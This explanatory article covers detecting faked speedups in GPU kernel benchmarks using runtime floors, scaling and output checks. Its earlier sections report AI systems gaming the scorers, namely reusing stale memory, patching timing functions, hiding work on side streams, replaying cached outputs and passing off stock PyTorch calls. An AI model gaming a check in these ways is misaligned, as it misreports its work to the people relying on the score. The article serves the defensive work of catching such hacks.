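# Detecting faked speedups from runtime, problem size and output variance

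## How a speed benchmark works and how its score can be faked

A speed benchmark is a set of programming tasks with an automatic scorer. For each task, the scorer runs a submitted program, checks its output and measures its runtime. Faster correct programs score higher. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare compilers, human programmers and, increasingly, AI models that write fast code. Some submissions raise the score without doing the work any faster, usually by exploiting a gap in how the scorer checks or times them. This is called a performance hack. It is a form of what machine-learning researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without serving the measure's purpose.

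Three checks catch many of these hacks from the program's observed behaviour alone. The first compares the runtime with the shortest time the hardware would need to move the task's data. The second tests whether the runtime grows with the problem size, and the third tests whether the output changes when the input changes. Most of the evidence on how well these checks work comes from benchmarks for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models.

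### Kernels and the movement of data

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. A kernel is a small program that runs one computation on them, such as multiplying two matrices or replacing every negative number in an array with zero (an operation called ReLU, common in neural networks). A running AI model is largely a long sequence of kernels. Most programmers use PyTorch, a Python library that supplies a ready-made kernel for each operation, and leave custom kernels to specialists who work in lower-level languages such as NVIDIA's CUDA.

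The numbers a kernel works on are stored in the GPU's main memory, which is large but slow relative to the arithmetic. The NVIDIA B200, a current data-centre GPU, has 192 gigabytes of main memory and can move at most 8 terabytes per second in or out of it, a rate called the memory bandwidth. Before the arithmetic units can use a number, it has to move from main memory through the cache, a much smaller and faster store on the chip, and the result has to move back. An operation like ReLU does almost no arithmetic per number, so moving the data takes nearly all of its running time.

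Much legitimate kernel optimization consists of moving less data to and from main memory. Suppose a model adds two arrays and then applies ReLU to the sum. With two stock kernels, the first writes the sum to main memory and the second reads it back. A single fused kernel avoids this round trip by applying ReLU while each sum is still on the chip. This reduction has a limit, because any correct program must read every input it needs and write every output at least once. That sets a minimum runtime for the task on a given chip, called its runtime floor.

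### The harness loop

The harness is the benchmark's own code, which prepares each task, runs the submitted program (the candidate) and scores it. Each task has a reference, a simple, trusted implementation that defines the right answer and is typically a few lines of PyTorch. The harness first fills the input arrays with random numbers generated from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole random sequence. Using the same seed gives the reference and the candidate identical data and lets anyone repeat the run. A new seed gives different data of the same shape.

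Next the harness runs the reference, keeps its output, runs the candidate and compares the two. They seldom agree to the last digit, because computers round at every step and a parallel program adds numbers in a different order. The harness therefore accepts differences up to a tolerance. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, use the plainest rule: on every test input, the largest difference anywhere in the output must stay below 0.001. The NVIDIA team of Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, stores three numbers for each workload, namely an absolute tolerance *a*, a relative tolerance *b* and the share of output elements that must match. In the usual form of such a rule, a candidate's value *y* matches the reference value *r* when

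|*y* − *r*| ≤ *a* + *b*|*r*|.

The team calibrated these limits for its ordinary-precision tasks by running the reference many times on random inputs and adding a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance that the runs required. Its harness repeats the comparison over several seeds and rejects infinities, invalid numbers and outputs that are all zeros when the reference's are not. Correct programs can fail because of rounding if the tolerance is too tight, while a program can pass without having computed the answer if it is too loose.

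The harness next times the program. Because code is still loading or compiling, the first few calls of any GPU program are slow, so the harness makes some untimed warm-up calls and then times many more. Lin and colleagues use 10 warm-up and 50 timed calls in each of three trials and report the mean. Tehrani and colleagues use 3 warm-up and 100 timed calls and take the median.

The main processor puts GPU work into a queue, called a stream, and carries on without waiting for it to finish. To time a kernel, the harness places one marker in the stream before the work and another after it, then reads the elapsed time between them from the GPU. This method can be exploited because a GPU can have several streams at once, and a marker in one does not, by default, cover work in another.

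A careful harness is also designed to run every timed call under the same conditions. The *SOL-ExecBench* harness locks the GPU's clock speed. Before each timed call, it overwrites 256 megabytes of memory to flush the cache, because the candidate could otherwise read inputs left there by the previous call instead of fetching them from main memory. It also gives the candidate fresh copies of its inputs at new addresses for each call.

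The result is a speedup, which is the reference's runtime divided by the candidate's. A speedup of 2 means the candidate takes half the time, and anything below 1 means it is slower than the reference. Some benchmarks replace the reference's runtime with that of a stronger baseline, such as code from PyTorch's own optimising compiler.

When developers train a model on such tasks, the speedup also becomes the training signal. Tehrani and colleagues give a wrong kernel a reward of zero and a correct one a reward of σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A correct kernel that matches the baseline receives about 0.55, and one three times as fast receives 0.90. Any change that shortens the measured time and still passes the comparison receives the same reward for the same measured speedup, however the runtime was reduced, so Tehrani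 and colleagues add separate defences against hacks.

All of this rests on four assumptions that are easy to overlook, and AI-written programs have broken each of them. The first is that the candidate does the same work in the timed calls as in the checked ones. The second is that all of its work happens between the two markers. The third is that the memory that will hold its output contains nothing useful beforehand. The fourth is that the candidate doesn't tamper with the clock, which may run in the same process.

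### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case came in February 2025 from Sakana AI, a Japanese startup. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes a system in which several language models translate PyTorch code into CUDA kernels and then improve them through an evolutionary search. It generates and tests variants, shows the models the correct ones in order of speed, and prompts them to write better ones, producing up to 40 kernels per task. The tasks came from KernelBench, a Stanford benchmark of 250 PyTorch programs that range from single operations to whole networks.

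Many of the reported gains were modest. On the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, the median speedup was 1.52. In one worked example, an image-recognition network, fusing an addition with the ReLU after it gave a speedup of 1.32, about what one would expect from saving a round trip to memory. But the company advertised kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations, and the project page of Lange and colleagues listed speedups as high as 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices and 381 times for instance normalization, a routine rescaling step in image models.

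Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the 381-fold speedup. No program can run below the floor, so a true speedup of that size requires that the stock PyTorch kernel had been taking at least 381 times as long as the hardware needs. That much waste is unlikely in a widely used library. It was also odd that, on one fused operation, the bare translation step had already produced a kernel reported as 112 times faster than PyTorch, even though its prompt did not ask for speed.

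Users on Twitter timed the published kernels again. One kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150 was about three times slower than the PyTorch code. Lange and colleagues credit one user, @main_horse, with helping to identify the cheat. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check. Their report says this happened in "a small percentage of cases". Sakana's public statement, which Halfacree (2025) quotes at length in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, says "a number of cases" and adds that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company also apologizes in the statement and promises to revise the paper. According to Halfacree's article, Sakana had already thrown out some early results before publication because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch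 run.

A candidate can reuse the reference's answer in this way without access to its code, if it happens to be given the same memory. The harness runs the reference, which writes the right answer into a block of GPU memory. When the harness no longer needs that block, PyTorch keeps it, without wiping it, for the next request of the same size. The candidate then asks for an output array, receives the same block with the old answer still in it, and returns it unchanged. The comparison finds a perfect match, and the measured time is close to zero because the candidate computed nothing. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark by its maintainers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists this among the common hacks they have seen, under the name of no-op kernels with memory reuse.

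Problems other than the memory exploit also inflated the numbers. In September 2025 a largely overlapping Sakana team, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), ran a revised version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 when they excluded the tasks they judged contaminated, meaning open to exploitation. That removed more than three quarters of the apparent gain over PyTorch. Perhaps not all of the drop was due to cheating, since some KernelBench tasks are known to have needlessly slow reference programs, which a legitimate kernel can beat by a wide margin. The team also shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

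### What agents do when the harness is stricter

*SOL-ExecBench*, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, gives the best count so far of how often the different hacks occur. It has 235 tasks drawn from 124 AI models. Lin and colleagues had their own AI agents optimise the reference programs, partly to obtain strong baselines, and checked every submission with automatic tests and a language model review. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for hacking, which implies a total of about 4,060. The figure covers one agent system on one benchmark and includes only the hacks that the checks caught.

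The largest group, 259 submissions, lowered the precision of the arithmetic. If a task calls for 32-bit numbers, for example, the candidate converts them to 16 bits, which a GPU can process much faster, and then converts the result back. The answer is slightly off, but within tolerance. Of all the hacks, this is the closest to ordinary engineering, because the program still computes an answer from its input, and kernel writers often lower precision legitimately. Lin and colleagues permit it on some tasks if the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance.

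Another 134 submissions replaced the timing functions. Python lets a running program replace almost any function in its own process, so a candidate that shares a process with the clock can replace the function that reports elapsed time with one that returns a smaller number. Programmers call this kind of replacement monkey patching, and it also has many legitimate uses.

In 100 cases the candidate ran its real computation on a second stream. The timing markers are in the main stream, so they record almost no time. If the computation finishes before the harness reads the output, the output is also correct. A few submissions got the same effect with background threads or with a PyTorch feature for running tasks in parallel.

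One variant could pass for an accident, since a human programmer could easily make the same mistake. CUDA lets a program record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it many times, which saves overhead, and PyTorch makes the recording on a separate stream. In one submission, the custom kernel was not launched on that stream. The kernel ran during the recording pass and filled the output array with correct results, but it was not recorded. Every replay in the timing loop was therefore empty and finished in negligible time, and the submission passed the correctness check because the results from the recording pass were still in the output array.

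Another 67 submissions replayed cached outputs. Such a submission computes the answer once, during the correctness check, and stores it. In the timing loop it recognises the input, often only by its memory address, and returns the stored answer or a copy of it. Related tricks skip the mathematics after the first successful check, or return a placeholder object that performs the computation only when the harness compares it with the reference, after the timer has stopped.

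These four groups add up to 560. If each rejected submission carries a single label, the rarer types account for the other 29.

Two more kinds of shortcut come from KernelBench rather than from this count. Some of its original tasks had outputs that hardly changed from one random input to the next, so a program could fill the output array with a constant and pass. Tehrani and colleagues, who trained GPT-5 to write kernels and inspected the results, also list six hacks that have little to do with timing. The program calls the stock PyTorch operation in place of a custom kernel, or wraps the stock result in a kernel that merely copies it. It adds zeros and multiplies by ones. It runs a kernel and discards the result, puts the optimised version in a branch that never executes, or defines a kernel and never calls it. In all six, PyTorch still does the work at about its usual speed, and the submission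 passes it off as the work of a custom kernel.

### Reading the code and watching it run

The obvious way to catch all this is to read the source code, and both teams do. Tehrani and colleagues first trace the program automatically from its entry point to see whether it can reach any custom kernel. They then give the code to a language model with a list of known hacks and a label for unknown ones. This is the right method for their six types, because a program that calls PyTorch behaves exactly like PyTorch, so measuring its runtime or output won't reveal anything wrong.

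But source review can also miss fakes. Lin and colleagues found submissions that carried precompiled machine code, disguised as a long string of text, and loaded it while running, so there was no readable kernel to review. In the recording case above, the source contains a complete and correct kernel, and the fault lies in which stream two libraries used. Language models also make mistakes when reviewing this kind of code. When Lange and colleagues tuned model-based reviewers for their follow-up benchmark, the reviewer for numerical errors judged 73% of kernels correctly, the one for memory errors 80%, and the one for compilation errors 82%. These reviewers were looking for bugs, not hacks, in sets of only 30 kernels, but there is little reason to expect deliberate tricks to be easier to spot.

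A list of known hacks also goes out of date. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that new exploits appear after each patch and are often harder to detect than the old ones. The main argument for watching behaviour is that it can expose a hack nobody has seen before. If a program finishes sooner than the chip could have read its input, then either it did not read all of its input in that time or the clock is wrong, whichever exploit was used. Outsiders can also run such a check. The people who re-timed Sakana's kernels needed a GPU and the published files, and they did not have to understand the exploit to see that the speedup was missing.

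Checking behaviour and checking source code therefore catch different hacks, with some overlap. For each family of hacks, the table shows whether it produces the symptoms that the three checks look for. The entries follow from how each hack works and assume a problem large enough that its runtime floor is well above the fixed time needed to start a kernel. Counts, where available, come from Lin and colleagues.

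| Hack | Count | Runtime below the floor | Runtime flat in size | Output independent of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered precision | 259 | Rarely; possible if arithmetic sets the floor | No | No |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | If the false number is low enough | If the false number is fixed | No |
| Work hidden on another stream | 100 | Yes | Yes | No, once the hidden work finishes |
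| Replayed cached output | 67 | Usually | Yes, unless it copies the stored answer | Yes, when new data arrives at an old address |
| Computation skipped after the first check | Few | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the second input on |
| Computation delayed until the comparison | – | Yes | Yes | No |
| Memory reuse with no computation | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reference has not just run |
| Constant answer | – | Often, since it skips reading the input | If the output stays small | Yes |
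| Stock operation passed off as a custom kernel | – | No | No | No |

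## Calculating the shortest possible runtime

Two hardware limits determine how fast any program can run on a given chip. One is the peak compute rate, the most arithmetic operations the chip can perform per second, and the other is its memory bandwidth. If a task needs *F* operations and the peak rate is *P*, the arithmetic takes at least *F*/*P* seconds. If the task has to move *B* bytes and the bandwidth is *W*, the transfers take at least *B*/*W* seconds. A good kernel fetches its next block of data while it is still computing on the last one, so the two times can overlap completely. The runtime floor is therefore the longer of the two and not their sum:

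T_min = max(*F*/*P*, *B*/*W*).

This formula is the core of the roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. They plotted a program's maximum speed against its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. The limit rises in a straight line until an intensity of *P*/*W*, where it reaches the chip's peak compute rate and turns flat, like a roof. A program below that intensity is memory-bound, and one above it is compute-bound.

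The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example in its guide to KernelBench v0.1. It multiplies two 4096 by 4096 matrices on an H100, the NVIDIA data-centre GPU that preceded the B200, using BF16 numbers, which take two bytes each. With *N* = 4096, each of the *N*² elements of the result takes *N* multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole product takes 2*N*³ operations, or about 137 billion. The H100 can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds (ms). Reading two matrices and writing one moves about 96 megabytes, which takes 0.029 ms at 3.35 terabytes per second (or 100.7 megabytes and 0.030 ms if a megabyte is exactly a million bytes). The shortest possible runtime is the larger of the two times, 0.138 ms.

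This product performs about 1,365 operations per byte, far above the H100's turning point of about 296. This ratio grows with matrix size, so on the same chip a product of matrices smaller than about 890 on a side would be memory-bound. ReLU is memory-bound at any size because it does one comparison for every four bytes it moves in BF16.

The lab calls its estimate very conservative. The estimate assumes that the arithmetic units never idle, that the kernel starts without delay and that the chip fetches each number from main memory only once. Real kernels don't fully meet any of these assumptions, so even well-optimised ones usually take longer than the estimated minimum.

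### Why a correct program cannot skip its input

The bandwidth floor depends on *B*, the number of bytes that every correct program must move. The usual count assumes that the program reads each input byte once and writes each output byte once. An adversary argument shows why a program cannot skip any of these reads or writes.

Suppose a program returns the right answer for some input without reading one of the input's elements. If only that element changes, the program still reads the same data, so it takes the same steps and returns the same answer. If the change alters the correct answer, the program is now wrong. A program that is right on every input must therefore read each element that could still affect the output.

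For most operations in a neural network, the program must read every input element. Changing any input of ReLU to a different positive number would change the result. To find the largest number in a row, a program must read the whole row, because any unread element might be the largest. In a matrix product, each element of the first matrix affects a row of the result unless every element it multiplies in the second matrix is zero. The program must also write every output element. The output memory could contain anything beforehand, so an element the program never writes is right only by luck or because an earlier run left the answer there.

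The argument proves that the program fails on some input, but the harness may never test that input. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-written kernels that computed only a prefix or a sample of the work and filled the rest with zeros. Such a kernel can pass a weak correctness check, so a second test based on runtime is useful.

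Some honest programs also move less data than their array sizes suggest. A program that tests whether an array contains a negative number can stop when it finds one. A lookup that fetches a thousand rows from a table of a million needs to read only those rows. Lower triangular matrices are zero above the diagonal, so a program that multiplies two of them can read about half of each. Counting the full output, it then moves about two matrices' worth of data, where the shapes suggest three. A transpose can move almost no data by returning the same block of memory with a new description of its layout, which PyTorch calls a view. Hari and colleagues treat this as gaming in their own tests, but concede that it can be acceptable if later code handles the unusual layout.

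In the extreme case, the output does not depend on the input at all. One KernelBench task multiplies two matrices, takes the maximum of each row, subtracts the mean and applies the GELU function. Taking the maximum leaves one number in each row, which is its own mean, so the subtraction always gives zero, and GELU of zero is zero. As Hari and colleagues point out, a program can pass this task by writing zeros without doing the matrix product. In each of these cases, a floor calculated from the array sizes is too high, and a correct program could run faster. Calculating *B* therefore requires working out which bytes the answer depends on.

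### The largest possible speedup

The floor also limits the speedup. Over a reference that takes T_reference, an honest candidate can gain at most a factor of

T_reference / T_min.

Suppose a reference applies five elementwise operations, such as scaling and ReLU, in a row to one large array. Each stock kernel reads and writes the whole array, so the chain moves ten arrays' worth of data, while a fused kernel that does all five operations moves only two. If memory bandwidth is the bottleneck throughout, fusion alone can speed up the chain by at most a factor of 5. For a one-gigabyte array on an H100, the minimum runtime falls from 2.99 ms to 0.60 ms.

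The factor is smaller if the operations need other data. For example, if each of the five also adds in a new array of the same size, the separate kernels move fifteen arrays and the fused one moves seven, which limits the speedup to 2.1. The factor can be larger than 5 if the stock kernels use memory inefficiently. The cap should therefore use the reference's measured runtime, which includes any such inefficiency.

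Speedup caps vary widely from task to task. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) calculated them for 270 KernelBench tasks on an H100, relative to ordinary PyTorch. The geometric mean was 4.3 for single operations, 21.6 for short sequences of operations and 10.2 for complete models. It was highest, at 54.6, for larger pieces of models, where PyTorch writes and rereads many intermediate results. On a set of 59 KernelBench tasks, Hari and colleagues put the average cap at 7.46. The fastest kernels that passed their screening for hacks had an average speedup of 3.91, about half the average cap.

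The size of a speedup therefore doesn't show by itself whether the speedup is suspicious. Lin and colleagues compared the speedup of each AI-written program in SOL-ExecBench with how far its runtime was from the floor, and found almost no correlation (0.10 on logarithmic scales). A program could be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum runtime. The speedup has to be compared with the cap for that task, which is only as accurate as the operation and byte counts used to calculate it.

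### Why bytes are safer to count than operations

The byte count is more reliable than the operation count. The task determines the number of bytes in the mandatory pass, but the number of operations depends on the algorithm, and a better algorithm may need far fewer.

Matrices can be multiplied in fewer than the 2*N*³ operations of an ordinary matrix product. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply matrices in two-by-two blocks with seven block products instead of eight. Ignoring the extra additions, one round of his method would cut the 0.138 ms in the Stanford example to about 0.121 ms. The method rarely saves time on GPUs, but it shows that a clever program could beat a compute floor that assumes 2*N*³ operations.

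The order of multiplication often matters more. Multiplying two 4096 by 4096 matrices together and then multiplying the result by a vector takes about 137 billion operations. Multiplying the vector by one matrix and then by the other gives the same answer, apart from rounding, in 67 million operations. Both orders need the same two matrices and vector from memory. Huang and colleagues found a real case in a DeepSeek attention layer that multiplies a chain of four arrays. The operation count varied 22-fold across the five possible orders, and the best order needed about half as many operations as working from left to right. A floor calculated from the left-to-right count would be about twice as high as it should be.

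One example of the danger is a KernelBench task that multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The inputs are a vector of 4096 numbers, which form the diagonal, and a 4096 by 4096 matrix, all in 32-bit floating point (FP32). The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, then runs a general matrix product. In their September 2025 follow-up study, Lange and colleagues report a kernel for this task that is 51 times faster.

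That kernel multiplies each row of the matrix by the matching number from the vector, which programmers call broadcasting. This gives exactly the answer the task requires. It takes about 17 million multiplications, while the reference performs 137 billion operations, nearly all on zeros.

The two minimum runtimes for this task differ by a factor of about 50. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak for ordinary FP32 arithmetic as 67 trillion operations per second, so the reference's operations need at least 2.05 ms. The mandatory pass reads the vector and the matrix and writes a matrix of the same size. Moving those 134 million bytes takes at least 0.040 ms.

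The leaderboard of the original AI CUDA Engineer project, also by Lange and colleagues, lists kernels for the same task that ran in 0.05 ms, with a speedup of 54.4. These figures imply a reference runtime of about 2.7 ms, which fits an H100 working at three quarters of its FP32 peak. If the reference's operation count sets the floor, the speedup is capped at about 1.3, and the kernels look impossible because they ran 40 times faster than the floor. If memory bandwidth sets the floor, the cap is just under 70, and the kernels look excellent but believable, at about a quarter above the minimum runtime.

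Other teams have found the same shortcut, with very different speedups. *KernelBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives an example of algorithmic optimisation in which a version by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieves a speedup of 13. *KernelZero* (2026) reports 13.59 on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, and *CUDA Agent* (2026) reports 73.31 over PyTorch's optimising compiler. *KernelOPT* (2026) reports the highest figure, 88.63. A kernel this simple can't vary much, so most of the spread probably comes from differences in the speed of the reference and the GPU. The last two figures exceed the cap of 70, but this isn't evidence of cheating, because a cap applies only to one reference runtime on one machine.

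Lange and colleagues exclude the task from their cleaned-up results because they consider its reference needlessly slow. That is a reasonable objection to the task, but it does not make the kernel a fake. A check that relied on the reference's operation count would have wrongly flagged the kernel as one.

### Precision and clock speed

The compute floor also depends on the peak rate *P*, which varies with the arithmetic unit and the number format. Besides its ordinary arithmetic units, a modern NVIDIA GPU has Tensor Cores, special units for multiplying matrices. They are much faster but mostly work at lower precision. In one mode, TF32, they take 32-bit numbers and drop some of the digits before multiplying. They are twice as fast in 16-bit formats as in TF32.

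Hari and colleagues calculate the floor for a 4096 by 4096 matrix product with inputs and outputs in FP32. They run their H100 at a constant 1,500 megahertz (MHz) to keep measurements stable, although it can reach 1,980 MHz. After reducing the peak rates in proportion, they get floors of 0.367 ms with TF32 and 0.183 ms with 16-bit arithmetic. The table adds floors for the ordinary FP32 units and for the full clock speed, calculated in the same way.

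| Arithmetic on the H100 | Peak at full clock (trillion operations per second) | Compute floor at 1,980 MHz | Compute floor at 1,500 MHz | Bandwidth floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary units | 67 | 2.05 ms | 2.71 ms | 0.060 ms |
| TF32, Tensor Cores | 495 | 0.278 ms | 0.367 ms | 0.060 ms |
| 16-bit, Tensor Cores | 989 | 0.139 ms | 0.183 ms | 0.060 ms |

The compute floor varies by a factor of about 15 with precision, and by another third with clock speed. The bandwidth floor is the same in every row because the task fixes the format in which numbers enter and leave main memory, whatever the kernel does with them on the chip, and the memory runs on its own clock. This is another reason to trust the byte count.

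A floor used to catch fakes should assume the fastest arithmetic that the rules and the tolerance allow. If it assumes ordinary FP32 units, a legitimate TF32 kernel can finish in a seventh of the time. Hari and colleagues use the TF32 floor to guide their AI agents towards kernels with room for improvement, but they use the 16-bit floor to detect cheats because the agents may use 16-bit arithmetic. If the harness does not hold the clock speed constant, the calculation should also use the highest clock speed the chip can reach. Overheating or a power limit may slow the chip below that speed, but this only makes honest programs slower relative to the floor.

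The peak rate on a specification sheet can be too high for this calculation. NVIDIA's page for the H100 lists a peak of 1,979 trillion BF16 operations per second, marked with an asterisk because it applies to matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the hardware can skip. The rate for ordinary matrices is half as high. Using the larger number gives a floor of 0.069 ms for the Stanford example, so a fake result of 0.1 ms would look possible.

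### Calculating floors automatically

Counting by hand is practical for one matrix product but not for hundreds of tasks with dozens of operations each. NVIDIA researchers therefore built SOLAR (Speed-of-Light Analysis for Runtime), which derives the shortest possible runtime from the reference code. Lin and colleagues used an early version for *SOL-ExecBench*. SOLAR works in three steps.

1. SOLAR runs the PyTorch reference once and records every operation, the size of every array and the flow of data between them. The result is an operator graph.
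2. It rewrites each operation as an einsum, a notation that gives each dimension of an array a letter. A matrix product applied to a batch of inputs becomes BMK, KN → BMN. The letter K is missing from the result, which means that the operation sums over that dimension.
3. It reads the counts off this notation and applies the floor formula. The number of multiply-and-add steps is the product of the sizes of all the letters, here B × M × N × K, and each step counts as two operations. The number of bytes is the total size of the arrays, with each array counted once.

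In one worked example, the task is a matrix product followed by an addition, taken from a language model called Jamba. SOLAR calculates that a fused kernel would have to move about 126 megabytes and perform 427 operations per byte. On a B200, the arithmetic takes longer than moving the data, and the shortest possible runtime is 0.06 ms.

For the second step, SOLAR keeps a table of conversions for known PyTorch operations. If an operation isn't in the table, a language model writes a conversion, and SOLAR tests it against the original operation before adding it. In the newer version that Huang and colleagues describe, the language model does a larger task that is easier to test. It translates the whole reference into simple loops, and SOLAR runs the translation and compares its output with the original's. A deterministic compiler then derives the einsums. This version also accepts JAX programs,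 where JAX is a rival to PyTorch.

The team did not have a language model estimate the shortest possible runtime directly because such estimates were unreliable. When they tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, it was right on 83% of the 270 KernelBench tasks but on only 38% of those drawn from larger pieces of models. Of its 46 errors, 20 were off by more than a factor of ten, enough to miss an obvious fake or flag a legitimate kernel. The output comparison catches most such mistakes, but a wrong translation can still pass if the test inputs do not reveal the difference.

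SOLAR can calculate the shortest possible runtime with or without fusion. In an example with two matrix products in a row, separate kernels would move 2.03 megabytes and need at least 1.00 microsecond on one model of the H100. Fusing them cuts the traffic to 0.99 megabytes, but the minimum falls only to 0.82 microseconds because the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The figure without fusion is useful for judging kernels one at a time, but it is unsafe as a test for cheating because a candidate can legitimately beat it by fusing the operations.

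The method also works for chips other than NVIDIA's. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CANN Bench*, calculate a hardware limit for each test case in a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors. They score each program by where its runtime falls between that limit and a PyTorch baseline.

Both SOLAR papers state that the tool works from the shapes of the arrays and ignores their values, so it can overlook savings from constants, compression, or structured and repeated data. The diagonal matrix is one such case. It has the same shape as an ordinary 4096 by 4096 matrix, so a count based on shape gives 137 billion operations.

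### Tighter limits on data movement

Counting only one mandatory pass over the data assumes that the chip can store each number for as long as it needs it. On-chip storage is limited, so a large task may have to fetch the same number from memory many times. The minimum memory traffic for a given algorithm can therefore be well above one pass.

In 1981, Jia-Wei Hong and H. T. Kung introduced the red-blue pebble game, which gives a lower limit on a calculation's traffic between fast and slow memory. The player places pebbles on a diagram of all the values that the calculation produces. A red pebble marks a value in fast memory and a blue pebble marks one in slow memory. Fast memory holds only *S* numbers, so the player has only *S* red pebbles. The player can compute a value only when all of its inputs have red pebbles. Each copy between the two memories counts as one move, and the lower limit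 is the smallest number of these moves that completes the calculation.

For matrix products, the amount of data moved depends strongly on how a program arranges its work. According to *Automated Derivation of Parametric Data Movement Lower Bounds for Affine Programs* (2019), a plain triple loop must fetch at least *N*³ numbers when a matrix does not fit in fast memory. A tiled program, which works on small square blocks at a time, needs only about 2*N*³/√*S*, where *S* is how many numbers fast memory holds. If *S* were about a million, a tiled program would move 268 megabytes in the Stanford example. That is 2.7 times the mandatory pass, but it would take 0.080 ms, which is still less than the arithmetic takes.

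*Deinsum* (2022) gives a general lower bound on traffic for a broad class of array programs. The bound is |*V*|/ρ, where |*V*| is the number of loop iterations and ρ is the computational intensity, a limit on how many iterations the program can complete per number moved. For the matrix product, |*V*| is *N*³, and setting ρ to √*S*/2 gives the traffic of the tiled program.

SOLAR uses Orojenesis, a modern descendant of this work that Qijing Huang and three co-authors published in 2024. Orojenesis searches for the way of dividing the computation into tiles that moves the least data, given the size of the on-chip storage. For single operations in KernelBench, Huang and colleagues found that PyTorch's average runtime was 4.3 times the simple floor but only 1.9 times the floor from Orojenesis. Most of the apparent room for improvement was therefore unavailable to any kernel using the same algorithm.

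A higher floor would also catch more fakes, but beating it is weaker evidence of cheating. The pebble game and Orojenesis both start from a particular set of steps, so an honest program that uses a different algorithm can beat their limits, just as the broadcasting kernel beats the operation count. The plain bandwidth floor is lower and misses more fakes, but no correct program can beat it with any algorithm, as long as *B* includes only bytes that the answer depends on and those bytes start out in main memory.

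## Flagging results that beat the calculated minimum

If a program finishes faster than its calculated minimum time, the program, the timing or the minimum is wrong. A detector needs a threshold that avoids flagging legitimate programs, and the people who run it need a way to find out which of the three is wrong.

### Where to set the threshold

The simplest detector flags every runtime below the floor. But timings vary a little from run to run, and an AI agent that tries dozens of versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest also tends to keep the luckiest measurement. An honest kernel close to the floor can dip below it by chance. Hari and colleagues, whose agents make 40 attempts per task, therefore allow a margin of 10% and flag a kernel only if

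T_measured < 0.9 × T_min.

The margin is too small to make up for a floor that assumes the wrong arithmetic. With the TF32 floor of 0.367 ms for the 4096 by 4096 matrix product, the detector would flag anything below 0.330 ms, including a legitimate 16-bit kernel that took 0.25 ms. Hari and colleagues therefore use the 16-bit floor of 0.183 ms, which lowers the threshold to 0.165 ms but also lets a fake that takes 0.25 ms pass. The choice of arithmetic makes no difference for a memory-bound task.

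The specified bandwidth is a safer choice for the formula than one measured with a small test program, even though few kernels reach it. On a graphics card with a specified bandwidth of 456 gigabytes per second, *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) reports a measured rate of about 270. Using the measured rate would make the calculated minimum 1.7 times higher and catch more fakes, but it could also flag an honest kernel that moves data faster than the test program. *TileMaxSim* (2026) describes such a kernel, which computes MaxSim, a score for how well a document matches a search query. On an H100, it moved 3,147 gigabytes per second, which is more than the bandwidth test reached on the same chip but less than the specified peak of 3,350.

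The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab advises a closer look even at kernels that run almost exactly at the floor, since the floor leaves out many delays that occur in real kernels. How suspicious such a result is depends on the bottleneck. Three independently written MaxSim kernels all came within 6% of peak bandwidth, so a simple memory-bound kernel can legitimately get close. A matrix product could match its compute floor only by keeping every arithmetic unit busy from the first cycle to the last, and real kernels lose time at the start and the end. A matrix product that comes within a percent or two of the floor is therefore worth rerunning on new inputs.

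### Reviewing the floor along with the program

In *SOL-ExecBench*, the floor is part of the score. If *T* is the candidate's runtime and T_b that of a strong baseline, the score is

*S* = 1 / (1 + (*T* − T_min) / (T_b − T_min)).

A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the floor scores 1. Below the floor, the formula fails because it gives the highest scores to the least plausible results. In the paper's example, the floor is 50 and the baseline is 100, so the score simplifies to 50/*T*. A runtime of 25 would score 2, and a runtime of 1 would score 50.

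Lin and colleagues therefore audit any program that runs below the floor, checking both the floor that SOLAR calculated and the program for hacking. They do the same when the baseline runs below the floor, though the error is then more likely to be in the floor, because a person has already reviewed the baseline. The rule has no margin for noise, but this matters less than it would in a detector that rejects programs automatically.

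Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, also send suspicious results to human reviewers. Their benchmark has 722 kernels for ordinary processors and GPUs. It flags submissions using a roofline limit, a threshold for implausible speedups and an automatic search of the source code for suspicious operations, such as reading timers or loading code at run time. Together these checks flagged 54 of 10,633 graded submissions (0.5%), few enough for people to inspect them all.

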